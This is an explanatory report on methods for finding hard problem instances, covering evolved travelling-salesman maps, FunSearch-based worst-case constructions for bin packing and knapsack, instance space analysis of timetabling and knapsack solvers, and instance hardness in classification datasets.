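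The maps that were hard for Chained Lin-Kernighan had more clusters than random maps, with the largest excess at two to six clusters. Their best tours had more very short links, more long links and fewer medium-length ones, as expected when a salesman makes many short steps inside a cluster and then a long trip to the next.

Clusters alone don't make a map hard, though. An earlier generator deliberately produced maps with about ten clusters each, and even the 50 hardest of those were easier for Chained Lin-Kernighan than the evolved maps. In *Phase transition properties of clustered travelling salesman problem instances*, Van Hemert and Urquhart varied the number of clusters and saw difficulty rise and then fall, much as it does in random 3-SAT. Van Hemert suspected that the position of the clusters and the way cities are divided among them also matter.

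The maps that were hard for cluster compensation are harder to explain. They had about as many clusters as random maps, and their cities were somewhat closer together. Closeness alone can't explain much, because shrinking a whole map doesn't change how its tours rank by length. The simplest explanation is that this variant does badly when there are no clusters to exploit, and that the effort it needs then depends heavily on the random seed.

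### From effort to quality to gaps

These maps were hard only in the amount of work they required. Chained Lin-Kernighan did 13 times the work on them, but it still found the best possible tour on 84.7% of them, compared with 95.8% of the random maps. Its tours were on average 0.03% longer than the best, which would matter little to someone who had time to wait.

Mersmann, Bischl and colleagues measured solution quality instead. They targeted 2-opt, a simpler method that removes two links from a tour and reconnects the pieces the other way round whenever that makes the tour shorter. They rated each map by the same ratio as in the courier example, using 2-opt's expected tour length. In slides on the same work, Mersmann (2012) adds that every feature used to predict difficulty must be computable without knowing the best tour, because a prediction that requires the solution first cannot help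 in choosing a solver.

Later searches compared solvers with one another. Smith-Miles, van Hemert and Lim (2010), in *Understanding TSP Difficulty by Learning from Evolved Instances*, evolved classes of maps that were easy or hard for particular algorithms. Smith-Miles and van Hemert (2011), in *Discovering the suitability of optimisation algorithms by learning from evolved instances*, looked for maps that were easy or hard for only one of two heuristics. They then trained a program that used a map's features to predict, with high accuracy, how much effort each heuristic would need and which would do better.

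MATILDA's *Optimization Problems*, an overview from the University of Melbourne, describes the variant that exploits clusters as the more powerful one, except on maps with little cluster structure. "More powerful" must refer to effort here, because Chained Lin-Kernighan did better on tour length in van Hemert's experiment. On random maps, cluster compensation needed less than a sixth as many exchanges as Chained Lin-Kernighan, but it found the best tour on only 6.26% of them and its tours were 2.08% too long on average.

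Researchers also applied this approach to other problems. *Evolving test instances of the Hamiltonian completion problem* (2020) used evolution to maximise the difference in running time between solvers. The task in this problem is to add as few links as possible to a network so that it contains a round trip through every point. MATILDA also lists small mixed-integer programs, evolved so that different rules for choosing the next variable produce search trees of very different sizes.

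An evaluator looking for maps that separate two solvers must choose whether to maximise the difference or the ratio between their efforts. On random maps, cluster compensation used on average 110,879 fewer exchanges than Chained Lin-Kernighan. On maps evolved to be hard for Chained Lin-Kernighan, it used 1,545,968 fewer, a difference 14 times as large, but the ratio between the two averages rose only from 6.6 to 8.4. A search that maximises the difference can therefore succeed by finding maps that are hard for both solvers. Maximising the ratio prevents this, because the ratio rises only when one solver's effort grows by a larger factor than the other's.

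Merely finding reversals with a gap search is not very informative. Smith-Miles and Lopes (2012), in *Measuring instance difficulty for combinatorial optimization problems*, point to the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no algorithm can be expected to beat all others on every problem instance. An algorithm that a study shows to be superior would probably lose on some untested instances. It is more useful to find out what those instances have in common, which requires many different ones.

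### Why the results come out alike

Plain evolution is bad at producing many different hard instances. In van Hemert's scheme, each generation has 29 children with two parents each, and each parent is the harder of two maps drawn at random. The hardest map can expect to fill about four of the 58 parent places, twice the average, while the easiest fills one only if it is drawn against itself. After a few generations most maps share ancestors, so mixing two of them changes little, and mutation replaces only about one city in a hundred. The final population is therefore close to 30 versions of a single map.

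Keeping one map from each of 190 runs avoids this, but each map then requires 17,400 runs of the target. The maps may still lack variety, because separate runs can produce the same pattern.

The knapsack problem shows how this happens. A solver must choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit, say 10 kg. Solver P always takes the most valuable item that still fits. Solver R takes the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. If one item weighs 10 kg and is worth 10, and another weighs 1 kg and is worth 2, R takes the lighter item first, has no room for the heavier one and ends with a value of 2, while P ends with 10. A search for instances on which P beats R could increase P's lead by lowering the lighter item's value from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.1, then to 1.01, without revealing anything new about R.

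One remedy is to set a minimum difficulty and then select for variety. Among the instances that meet the minimum, the search repeatedly discards the one that adds least to the spread of some feature, such as the share of the items' total weight that the knapsack can hold. Bigger mutations also help, because moving a whole group of cities at once can produce layouts that a long series of single moves would rarely reach.

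*Novelty search* rewards an instance for being unlike those found so far. Its novelty is the average distance, measured in features, to its k nearest neighbours in the population and in an archive of earlier finds. To keep the instances hard as well, the searcher can combine the two:

score = w × gap + (1 − w) × novelty

Suppose that two features, each scaled from 0 to 1, describe a knapsack instance, and that the archive holds instances at (0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2). A new instance at (0.2, 0.25) has a gap of 0.9, and another at (0.8, 0.6) has a gap of 0.7. With k = 2, their novelties are 0.05 and 0.66. With w = 0.5, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.68, so the searcher selects the second, whereas a search based on the gap alone would have selected the first.

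Alejandro Marrero, Eduardo Segredo, Coromoto León and Emma Hart applied novelty search to the knapsack problem in 2022. One run per target solver was enough to produce instances that covered a broad range of features and on which that solver beat the others. The margin of victory also varied widely, though the search had not selected for that. A related approach directly targets the empty parts of an instance space. All such methods share a weakness. They use features to judge how different instances are, but two instances can have very different features and still defeat a solver for the same reason.

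### Searching for programs instead of instances

Evolved maps, even a varied set of them, are long lists of numbers that somebody has to interpret. An alternative is to search for short computer programs that print instances. A one-line program is short enough for a person to read, and it can only produce a list with some regularity in it.

Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, evolved hard instances with FunSearch, an evolutionary method from Google DeepMind in which a language model mutates programs. FunSearch keeps a database of Python programs and their scores. It picks one, shows the code to the language model and asks for a similar program with a better score, without revealing how the score is computed. It then runs the new program, measures how badly the target algorithm does on the instance it generates, and stores the program with its score. People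 then simplify and extend the best programs, so the team calls the whole procedure Co-FunSearch, where "Co" stands for "collaborative".

Their clearest result concerns bin packing, in which items of different sizes must go into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. The Best-Fit rule puts each arriving item into the fullest bin with room for it. The items arrive in random order, so the searcher chooses their sizes but not their sequence. The difficulty measure is the average number of bins Best-Fit uses over 10,000 random orders, divided by the smallest possible number.

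FunSearch began with three items of sizes 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, to be packed into bins of capacity 1. It found a list of 14 items: seven of size 0.114, five of size 0.08, one of 0.2 and one of 0.6. These fit into two bins, but Best-Fit needed almost 1.498 times as many on average. The researchers noticed the repeated sizes and tried a simpler pattern, with *a* items of size 1/*a* and *b* items of size 1/*b*.

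Six items of size 1/6 fill one bin exactly, and seven items of size 1/7 fill another. Best-Fit's behaviour on these items is easier to follow if every size is multiplied by 42, so that a bin holds 42 units, the larger items take 7 and the smaller ones take 6. The items total 84 units, so a packing in two bins must fill both exactly. The only ways to make 42 from sevens and sixes are six sevens or seven sixes, so once a bin contains both sizes it can never be full, and a third bin is needed.

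Best-Fit mixes them almost at once. It puts every item into the first bin for as long as there is room, so the bin stays pure only if the items happen to arrive in the right order. There are 1,716 possible orders of large and small items. If all six large ones come first, the packing succeeds. It also succeeds if the first six items are all small, because the remaining 6 units are then too little for a large item, and Best-Fit leaves them free until the last small item arrives, at any of seven positions. That makes eight good orders. In the other 1,708, Best-Fit uses three bins, and the average ratio is

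(3 − 8/1716) / 2 ≈ 1.498

The same counting argument works for m items of size 1/m and m + 1 items of size 1/(m + 1). When m is at least 2, the items go into two bins in m + 2 of the possible orders and into three bins in all the others.

| m | Possible orders | Orders that fit two bins | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 35 | 5 | 1.429 |
| 4 | 126 | 6 | 1.476 |
| 6 | 1,716 | 8 | 1.498 |
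| 10 | 352,716 | 12 | 1.49998 |

The ratio gets arbitrarily close to 1.5 but never reaches it. The smallest case in the table already matches 1.3, the best lower bound before this work.

### Four targets

Nikoleit and colleagues searched in the same way for instances that are hard for three other algorithms. They compared FunSearch with a local search that makes small random changes to an instance's numbers and keeps the ones that improve it. They took the best of 30 trials for each method.

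| Problem | Earlier bound | Local search | FunSearch | After work by people | Known upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knapsack | 2.0 | 1.93 | 646.92 | grows without limit | exponential |
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 | 16 |
| Gasoline | 2.0 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 | none |

For the knapsack problem, the target is the Nemhauser-Ullmann algorithm, which adds items one at a time and keeps a list of the selections that no other selection beats on weight or profit without being worse on the other. The score is the length of the longest intermediate list divided by the length of the final one. A high score means the algorithm did a lot of work to produce a short final list. The list can shrink when a late item makes earlier selections pointless. For example, a selection of two items, each with weight 2 and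 profit 1, may stay on the list until the algorithm adds a single item with weight 4 and profit 4, which brings more profit for the same total weight.

FunSearch produced 27 items with no obvious pattern. The researchers reduced them to a few repeated types, replaced some of these with powers of two, and adjusted the profits and weights slightly so that no two useful selections tied. They then proved that the ratio grows at least on the order of n^((√n − 3)/2), where n is roughly half the number of items. For n = 100, that expression is ten million. The algorithm's running time can therefore exceed any polynomial in the size of the input and the output, which settled an open question. In a later construction, the ratio grows exponentially.

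In hierarchical clustering, the solver groups points into clusters for every number of clusters, and must make each grouping by merging two clusters from the previous one. The score measures how much worse the groupings must be under this restriction than if the points were grouped afresh each time. In the family that the researchers built from FunSearch's output, the merge that is best while there are many clusters is a mistake when only two are left. The resulting bound rises with the number of dimensions, from 1.13 in four dimensions towards the golden ratio, about 1.618.

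The gasoline problem is to place fuel canisters around a circular road so that a car can get round with the smallest possible tank. The generalised version has several kinds of fuel. FunSearch was used to find instances of this version on which a rounding method performs badly. It started from the best construction already known, and people changed very little in the program it returned. The rounding method had been conjectured never to do worse than twice the optimum, but on larger instances of the same pattern its solutions reached 4.65 times the optimum.

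The comparison with local search somewhat overstates FunSearch's advantage. Local search ran for three minutes on instances of fixed size, such as 20 knapsack items or 8 points to cluster, while FunSearch's programs could produce larger instances. The two methods scored nearly the same in bin packing, where their instances were close in size (13 items against 14).

FunSearch also failed to recover bounds that people had already found for a version of the clustering problem with a different objective. On Ward's method, another way of clustering, local search improved the record slightly more than FunSearch did, and neither result generalised. The starting program also mattered. When the researchers began with a bare list of numbers, the language model mostly replaced them with other numbers, but starting with a program that contained a loop led to better results. Starting from the best known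 construction gave high scores at first, but they then stopped improving.

People also chose the targets, wrote the scoring rules, picked out the programs with a readable pattern, and supplied the proofs. Some of the highest-scoring programs were full of arbitrary constants and had no pattern that people could use.

### What a proof adds

Local search found a list of 13 items on which Best-Fit needs 1.478 times the optimal number of bins. The proved family raises this ratio by only about 0.02, but it is more informative. The 13 sizes, such as 0.003, 0.073 and 0.219, have no evident pattern and show only that Best-Fit does badly on that list. A programmer could add a special rule for the list without learning why Best-Fit fails. The family covers infinitely many lists and shows that Best-Fit fails because it mixes sizes that only pack well when kept apart, a problem any repair has to address.

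Whether a single instance is enough depends on the claim being tested. The gasoline conjecture put the limit at twice the optimum, so one computed instance with a ratio above 2 refutes it. The knapsack question was about growth, and some polynomial is large enough to fit any finite set of instances, so only an infinite family of instances could settle it.

The gasoline results also show where computation alone is not enough. With two kinds of fuel, the ratio rises from 1.25 to 2.17, 2.90, 3.39 and 3.68 as the instances get bigger, and the target algorithm's objective value and the optimum both grow linearly. If this pattern continues, the ratios approach 4, 6 and 8 for two, three and four kinds of fuel. Nikoleit and colleagues could not prove that it does, so the largest ratio they can confirm is 4.65.

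The proof for the bin-packing family covers only cases where the best packing uses two bins, so Best-Fit wastes only one, however many items there are. It doesn't imply that a warehouse whose goods fill 1,000 bins would need 1,500 with Best-Fit. The ratio on instances that need many bins is a separate question, and FunSearch found no interpretable improvement on the known bound there. The family also doesn't change the upper limit of 1.7, which other mathematicians had proved earlier.

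### Using hard instances to improve an algorithm

An instance on which an algorithm does badly can also serve as a training example. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) studied a rule that Microsoft uses to route traffic through its network. The rule sends small demands along their shortest paths and then routes the large ones optimally. An analysis program used a mathematical model of the rule to find inputs on which the rule does badly. In one group of these inputs, a few large demands shared a bottleneck with many small ones, which were routed first and used up its capacity.

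The team showed such inputs to a language model, explained what had gone wrong, and asked for improved rules. One of the new rules dealt with the large demands first. On 1,500 inputs held back for testing, the largest loss compared with optimal routing fell to 0.5% of the original rule's. Ordinary FunSearch, which scores candidates on random inputs, reduced it to 14%. The new rules also did better on average and took no longer to run.

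Most of this evidence concerns the original rule's weaknesses, because the analysis program needs a mathematical model of its target and had one only for that rule. Karimi and colleagues therefore kept using the inputs that were bad for the original rule. They did run a new search for bad inputs on a larger network of 196 nodes, where the worst loss fell from 46% to 27%, a real but much smaller improvement.

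*Co-evolution* continues the search for hard instances as the algorithm changes. In ACEvo, a system by Duan, Liu and colleagues, language models write both the programs that generate instances and the programs that solve them. The system keeps generators whose instances the current solvers do badly on, and solvers that do well on the current instances.

The generated maps were harder. On travelling salesman maps of 1,000 cities, an established hand-designed method produced tours 1.65% longer than the reference tours on standard maps and 7.79% longer on generated ones. The co-evolved solver improved on this method less than one might expect. It cut the excess from 7.29% to 5.48% on generated maps of 400 cities, but only from 7.79% to 7.67% on those of 1,000 cities, and the two methods were about equal on standard maps.

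Feedback from the hard maps does seem to have improved the solver. When Duan and colleagues switched off this adversarial feedback, the solver's excess tour length on hard maps rose from 8.10% to 11.43%. Since those maps came from the same process as the solver, a fairer test is TSPLIB, an old public collection of maps. There the co-evolved solver matched or beat its rivals, also written by language models, on most maps. On one map of 439 cities, however, its tour was 0.60% too long, compared with 0.13% for the best rival.

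## Mapping the space of possible instances

An evolved instance proves that an algorithm can do badly, but it doesn't show which other instances would also cause trouble. To find out, researchers can use an *instance space*, a map, usually two-dimensional, on which instances with similar features tend to lie close together. They mark how each algorithm did on each instance to see where it does well, where it does badly and where nobody has tested it. Smith-Miles and Muñoz set out the method step by step in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing* (2022).

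### Rice's framework

The method grew out of a question that the computer scientist John Rice posed in 1976. Given a new problem, how can one pick the algorithm that will do best on it without running them all? Rice's framework has four parts:

- the problem space, which contains every instance that might come up
- the feature space, in which a list of measurements f(x) describes each instance x
- the algorithm space, which contains the algorithms on offer
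- the performance space, in which y(α, x) records how well algorithm α does on x

The aim is to learn a rule that looks only at f(x) and names the algorithm with the best expected y(α, x).

Choosing between the two couriers from the start of this report requires only one feature. Suppose the eastern cities are at 1, 3 and 7 km and the only western city is w km away. If w is below 1, the rule should pick the nearest-neighbour courier, who goes west first and drives the shortest route. If w is above 1, both couriers drive the same route, so the choice doesn't matter.

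Rice's rule applies to one instance at a time. Instance space analysis uses the same data to evaluate both the algorithms, across many kinds of instance, and the test set itself.

### From a table of results to a map

The analysis starts with a table in which each row lists an instance's features and each algorithm's result on it. Smith-Miles and Muñoz give an example from university timetabling, where a program must assign lectures to rooms and times. They used 8,199 instances, 32 features and two strong algorithms from a 2007 competition, SACP and TSCS. An algorithm's score is the number of conflicts left in its timetable. The two algorithms performed about equally well overall. SACP did better on 26% of the instances, TSCS did better on 29%, and they tied on the other 45%.

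The user then defines a good result, either by a fixed threshold or by closeness to the best algorithm's performance. Smith-Miles and Muñoz call this choice somewhat arbitrary and warn that it significantly affects the results. In the timetabling example, "good" meant no worse than the other algorithm, so a single extra conflict could make a good result bad.

Next, the software picks a few features. For each algorithm, it keeps the feature that correlates most strongly with performance, along with any others whose correlation is above 0.3. It sorts these into groups of similar features, tries combinations with one feature from each group, and chooses the combination that best predicts which results are good. In the timetabling example, it kept 7 of the 32 features.

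This filter can miss a feature whose relationship to difficulty isn't linear. In random 3-SAT, difficulty rises and then falls as the ratio of clauses to variables grows. In a sample spread evenly around the peak, the correlation between ratio and difficulty could be close to zero, so the software might discard the most informative feature.

The projection then squeezes the chosen features into two coordinates. Suppose there are n instances, m features and k algorithms. Let F be the m × n table of feature values and Y the k × n table of results, with every row rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The software looks for three matrices A, B and C that

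minimise ‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², where Z = AF

A (2 × m) turns features into map coordinates, so each column of Z is the position of one instance. B (m × 2) estimates the features from that position, and C (k × 2) estimates the results. ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, so the first term is the total squared error in the estimated features and the second is the same for the results. When both are small, each feature and each algorithm's performance rises steadily from one side of the map to the other, which makes the map easy to read.

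Infinitely many maps have the same lowest error, because B and C can undo any rotation or stretching of Z. The software solves the problem from 30 random starting points and keeps the map on which distances between instances correlate best with the distances computed from all the features.

On the timetabling map, each of the seven features moves an instance in a fixed direction from the centre. Four of them are enough to show how this works.

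| Feature, one standard deviation above average | Shift on the map |
| --- | --- |
| Slack (seats available minus seats needed) | 0.67 right, 1.07 up |
| Number of rooms that suit a course | 0.72 right, 1.14 up |
| Conflicts between courses with the same teacher | 0.90 right, 0.26 down |
| Number of rooms | 0.67 left, 0.32 up |

The shifts add up, and the first two are almost identical. An instance with one standard deviation more room choice than average and one standard deviation less slack therefore lands almost on the average instance, 0.05 to the right and 0.06 up. Yet slack was the feature that best separated the algorithms. SACP did best when slack was above 400 seats, and TSCS did best when it was between 200 and 400. Two instances that favour different algorithms can therefore share a point on the map, and some loss of this kind is unavoidable when seven numbers are reduced to two.

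### Predictions, footprints and the boundary

For each algorithm, the software trains a classifier that predicts from an instance's position on the map whether the algorithm will perform well. A selector combining the two timetabling classifiers picked a best algorithm for 87.7% of instances, compared with 74.4% for always choosing TSCS.

That seemingly large gain had little practical effect. Always choosing TSCS left an average of 949.9 clashes, the selector left 948.9, and a perfect selector would have left 948.1. The two algorithms usually did about equally well, so picking the wrong one made almost no difference.

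A *footprint* is the region where the evidence supports good performance. The software finds dense clusters of instances on which the algorithm did well, ignores isolated ones, and draws a tight outline around each cluster. It also draws footprints for best performance. If two of these overlap, the algorithm with the weaker record in the overlap loses it. Three numbers describe a footprint:

- *area*, its share of the part of the map that the instances occupy
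- *density*, the number of instances per unit of area, relative to the whole map
- *purity*, the share of the instances inside it on which the algorithm did well

Suppose a map has 200 instances and an algorithm does well on 100 of them. Its footprint covers 30% of the area and encloses 80 instances, 72 of them good. The density is 40% of the instances divided by 30% of the area, or 133%, and the purity is 72/80, or 90%. (The tutorial's prose defines purity as the share of all good results that fall inside the footprint, which would be 72% here, but its published procedure computes the 90%.)

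In the timetabling example, SACP's footprint for best performance covered 36.5% of the map with a purity of 74.7%, and TSCS's covered 29.6% with a purity of 73.0%. The two algorithms tied on 45% of the instances, and the software broke ties at random, which alone would lower both purities.

On the map, the 21 real timetabling problems, all from the University of Udine in Italy, lay far from the randomly generated ones. The Udine problems were larger and had fewer teacher conflicts, which suggests that the random generator gave each teacher too many classes. They were also easy for both algorithms, which got very similar results, so they were of little use for comparing the two.

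While building the map, before it makes any predictions or footprints, the software also estimates where instances can exist. It starts with every combination of the features' lowest and highest values, which gives 2^m combinations for m features, or 128 for seven. It then removes combinations that contradict strong correlations, such as the highest value of one feature with the lowest value of another that normally rises with it. Finally, it projects the remaining combinations onto the map and draws an outline around them.

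Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe this as a theoretical boundary beyond which no instance can exist. That holds only if the limits on the features are theoretical, as with the density of a network, which must lie between 0 and 1. By default, the software sets the limits to the lowest and highest values in the sample, and a new instance may well fall outside them.

### Evolving an instance for an empty spot

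A gap inside the boundary may mean that no such instance can exist, or only that nobody has made one. To find out, researchers choose a target point t in the gap and search for an instance x that minimises

‖A f(x) − t‖

which is the distance on the map between the instance and the target. This search rewards an instance for its position, whereas the searches in the previous section rewarded it for defeating an algorithm. The researchers run the algorithms only afterwards, and the result can go either way.

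Early work used graph colouring, the problem of colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that linked points always differ. *Evolving Hard Instances for Graph Colouring Problems* (Bowly, 2014) proposed a genetic algorithm to reach parts of the feature space that random graphs miss. Smith-Miles and Bowly extended this work in 2015, generating 8,278 new graphs. *Machine scheduling instance generation by reverse engineering from instance space analysis* (Gahm, Wimmer and Tuma, 2025) compares the four strategies Smith-Miles and Bowly tried. Rewarding graphs only for being far from known ones trapped the search in a few regions. Target points on a grid or along the boundary produced many graphs very far from any known ones. The best compromise was to keep the targets close to known graphs but well spread out, and to let them evolve too.

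The new graphs came much closer to the boundary than the existing test graphs. Any conclusion about colouring algorithms drawn only from the older graphs was therefore based on a smaller part of the map than necessary.

In black-box optimisation, a solver looks for the lowest value of a function without seeing its formula. In *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization* (2020), Muñoz and Smith-Miles evolved 1,520 functions, some to match the features of functions in a standard benchmark and others to fill empty regions of the instance space. They then found 333 functions that were exceptionally easy or hard for just one of three solvers.

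Of these, 275 were hard only for BFGS, a solver that follows slopes. This did not surprise Muñoz and Smith-Miles, because their method did not steer the search toward functions with useful slopes. Many of the functions at the edges of the map were mostly flat, with cliffs or narrow spikes. They reveal a weakness of BFGS that anybody who knows how the solver works could have predicted.

If the eight features captured everything that affects the solvers' performance, the functions evolved to match the benchmark should have been about as hard as the originals. But among functions of two variables, 25% of the matched ones were hard only for BFGS, compared with 11% of the benchmark functions. The matching wasn't perfect, and the difference did not appear with ten variables. Still, the result suggests that two functions can have similar values for all eight features and differ in a way that substantially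 affects one solver's performance.

Muñoz and Smith-Miles also mapped functions evolved to maximise the performance gap between two algorithms. Most of them fell in one part of the region that the benchmark already covered. Functions generated to match target positions on the map reached much further, but each took about two hours with two variables and twelve hours with ten, mostly because the features were slow to calculate.

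### Where the hard knapsack problems are

*Where are the hard knapsack problems?* (Pisinger, 2005) argued that the usual test instances for the knapsack problem were too easy and proposed harder kinds. Smith-Miles, Christiansen and Muñoz (2021) addressed the same question by mapping the instances in *Revisiting where are the hard knapsack problems? via Instance Space Analysis*. They generated 200 instances of each of 20 kinds, each with 1,000 items, and timed three solvers that always find the best solution: EXPKNAP, MINKNAP and COMBO.

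Most of the hard instances lay in two clusters. In one, an item's profit was closely tied to its weight, for example equal to the weight plus a constant. In the other, many items offered exactly the same profit per kilogram. Both patterns make it hard for a solver to rule items in or out early, because few items are clearly better than others.

Some instances were hard for only one solver. On one kind, where every weight is even and every profit equals the weight, MINKNAP averaged 651 milliseconds and COMBO averaged 0.07 milliseconds. COMBO checks whether the weights share a common factor that it can divide out, which probably explains most of the difference.

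One group of instances landed near the wrong cluster, even though its items were structured like those in the cluster with equal profits per kilogram. A single feature caused the error: the profit of the least profitable item, which was unusually large because the group contained no small items. Smith-Miles and colleagues could spot the error because they knew how they had generated the instances.

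They then chose 26 target points in gaps and along the boundary, favouring areas that seemed likely to contain hard instances, and evolved 1,300 new instances. For 260 of these, the search changed the profits of individual items. For the other 1,040, it adjusted the settings of four generators modelled on existing kinds of instance. The table gives COMBO's running times in milliseconds.

| Instances | Average | Longest |
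| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit equals weight plus a constant | 0.33 | 2.34 |
| Profit is weight rounded up to a multiple of 3 | 9.33 | 68.30 |
| The same, with large items only | 21.16 | 187.18 |
| Evolved by changing individual profits | 0.99 | 18.29 |
| Evolved by adjusting a rounding generator | 6.57 | 357.61 |

The search found one instance that took COMBO almost twice as long to solve as any original instance, but most of the evolved instances were easy. When Smith-Miles and colleagues rebuilt the map with the new instances included, the gaps were smaller and the misplaced group was closer to related instances. The recommendation was still to use COMBO almost everywhere and MINKNAP in a small area of easy instances.

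They take the similarity of the two maps as a sign that the map has stabilized. This is fair evidence about the kinds of instance they studied but weaker for knapsack problems in general, since the new instances all came from modifying old ones or from generators based on them. Gahm and colleagues report that Jooken and co-workers later made instances harder than the evolved ones, using a generator with well-chosen settings and no target points. The novelty search described earlier doesn't use target points either.

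The knapsack map is of little use for choosing a solver on the spot. Some of its features require sorting the items, which often takes longer than solving the instance with MINKNAP or COMBO.

### Working backwards from the map

Gahm and colleagues replaced the search with a calculation. Their main example is a scheduling problem with one machine and a list of jobs, each with a processing time, a due date and a weight for how much its lateness matters. The aim is to minimise the total weighted lateness.

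They started from 3,425 existing instances, each described by seven features: the number of jobs, and the mean and standard deviation of the processing times, due dates and weights. They made the map with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the two directions in which the features vary most and doesn't use data on how the algorithms perform. Then they laid a grid of 1,024 target points over the map and reversed the projection to get a value for every feature at each point.

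An ordinary generator turned these values into an instance. For example, if the reversed features specify processing times with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the generator draws them uniformly from 33 to 67, the range that has that mean and spread. Gahm and colleagues discarded 161 instances with unreasonable values, such as fewer than ten jobs, and kept 863.

Van Bulck and Goossens generated sports timetables from a map. They rejected simply reversing the map because that ignores how features constrain each other, and instead used an optimisation model to find allowed combinations of features. Gahm and colleagues respond that choosing features carefully avoids most of this problem, and their scheduling instances were close to the targets.

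Reversal has another limitation. It starts from two coordinates, so the feature values it produces all lie on a flat plane within the seven-dimensional feature space. The new instances can spread evenly over the map and still leave most combinations of features untried. For the single-machine problem, the map retained 92% of the variation in the original features, so little was lost relative to the old instances. But a high percentage does not guarantee varied instances. In a second scheduling problem, with several machines, one set of features retained 90% of the variation and filled its map well, but produced too little variety in the number of machines. Gahm and colleagues instead chose a set that retained only 73%.

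Gahm and colleagues ran 15 heuristics on the old and new single-machine instances. Exactly one heuristic found the best schedule of the 15 on 89.2% of the new instances, compared with 51.9% of the old ones. They conclude that the new instances are more challenging, though it would be safer to say that they separate the heuristics better. When due dates are loose, several heuristics may finish every job on time and tie, so removing such instances raises the percentage with a single winner. A single winner doesn't show that an instance is hard, because the winning schedule may be very close to the best possible one or far from it.

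The results also showed that DTS, a heuristic that generally did well, was weaker in some regions. There it improved on the worst schedule by only 30% to 50%, compared with 50% to 60% for an older rule called AR. But no heuristic dominated any region, so users can't choose a heuristic from the map.

Gahm and colleagues deliberately ignored algorithm performance when generating instances. In their view, whether an instance counts as hard reflects only the current state of research, because a new algorithm may solve it easily, as COMBO did with many knapsack problems. Their approach keeps today's algorithms from influencing the test set, but the map still depends on which instances went into it. When they added 50 unusual instances to the other 3,375, the shape of the map changed drastically. The added instances had 1,000 jobs each, more than any of the others, and some had processing times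 up to ten times as long.

### Arguments about the projection

Sim and Hart, in *Evolutionary Approaches to Improving the Layouts of Instance-Spaces*, object to the reliance on PCA in most maps of optimisation problems. They examined 950 travelling salesman instances, evolved to be easy or hard for the two Lin-Kernighan variants described earlier. Pairs of instances with similar features often produced very different results, and distance in features correlated only weakly with distance in performance. A projection that only preserves distances between features therefore can't be expected to group instances by which solver performs better.

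Sim and Hart instead evolved the projection itself. A formula or a small neural network takes an instance's features and outputs two coordinates, and the search favours projections that place instances won by the same solver near each other. One version counts how many of an instance's 15 nearest neighbours have the same winner. They then tested each layout by having a classifier predict the winner on held-out instances.

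Using all 17 features, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the winner correctly 84.7% of the time with the PCA map and 97.2% with the best evolved formula. The scores of the failed neural networks imply that always naming the more frequent winner would be right 80% of the time, so the PCA map improved on that by less than five percentage points.

The evolved maps are harder to read. Some place many instances on the same point, which helps the classifier but hides the differences between those instances. The coordinates are also no longer simple sums of features, so a reader can't tell from an instance's position whether it has, say, more clusters than average.

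Sim and Hart compared their maps with PCA and UMAP, another standard technique, but not with the projection Smith-Miles and Muñoz now use, which takes performance into account. The 97.2% therefore doesn't show how much better a curved map would be than the current straight-line one. Smith-Miles and Muñoz welcome alternative projections. They also mention a way to select instances so that over-represented kinds don't distort the map, and a proposal to do without hand-made features.

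A better projection would not solve the problem of empty regions. Muñoz and Smith-Miles concede that some gaps may be unreachable, and that their features reflect what people already think makes a problem hard. Gahm and colleagues describe a time-series study in which Kang and others aimed for 1,024 points spread evenly over a map. Large areas stayed empty, apparently because some combinations of features can't occur. Even the instances that a search does find may never come up in practice. Testing an algorithm on them helps people understand it, but is much less useful to someone who has to schedule a factory.

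### What a map of language-model questions would need

Smith-Miles and Muñoz say researchers have applied the method to fields including machine-learning classification, black-box optimisation, forecasting and several kinds of combinatorial problem. They do not list test questions for language models. The calculations would carry over easily, with a question in each row of the table and each model's pass rate as the results, but the features would be difficult to find.

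An instance space requires features that a program can measure from the question and its worked solution. Candidates include the length of the question, the number of steps in the solution, how rare the necessary facts are, and ratings of how much the question demands of various abilities. Luo and colleagues' map of BIG-Bench Hard items, described earlier, doesn't supply such features. It infers an item's position from which models passed it, so it can't place a question that no model has tried, and it gives no instructions for writing one.

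The list of features would also have to include things that seem irrelevant to difficulty. A map based only on logical structure would put Verma's original formulas and their shuffled versions at the same points, although one model solved the originals and failed on most of the shuffled ones. The correct answer would have to be a feature too, because some models favour "yes" or "no".

Filling the gaps would be harder still. A search can freely change the weights and profits in a knapsack problem, and the result is always another knapsack problem with a definite best solution. But a search that edits a question until it needs eight steps of reasoning and only common facts may leave it ambiguous or without a correct answer.

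## Hard cases for classifiers and vision models

Photographs pose a similar problem, because a person chose the label that counts as correct and no calculation can confirm it. A search for inputs that a trained classifier gets wrong will therefore find mislabelled and ambiguous cases along with real weaknesses. The simplest searches only rank the examples in an existing dataset.

### Instance hardness

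*Instance hardness* is the share of a varied set of classifiers that get an example wrong. For an example x with label y, and L classifiers trained without it,

IH(x, y) = (number of classifiers that do not predict y for x) / L

Leaving x out of the training data matters because many classifiers can memorise the examples they train on. The usual method is to split the dataset into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set.

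Researchers applied this measure to more than 190,000 examples from 64 datasets, using nine learning methods that tend to make different mistakes. At least half of the methods misclassified 17.5% of the examples, and all nine misclassified 2.3%.

The main cause of instance hardness was overlap between classes. One way to measure overlap is to find an example's k nearest neighbours and calculate the share with a different label. If four of the five flowers most similar to a given flower belong to another species, the share is 0.8. But a mislabelled flower gets the same high figure as an unusual flower with the correct label, so neither overlap nor instance hardness can be used to distinguish them. When the researchers removed examples with a hardness above 0.7 from the training data, most of the nine methods became more accurate, even though the test data still included such examples.

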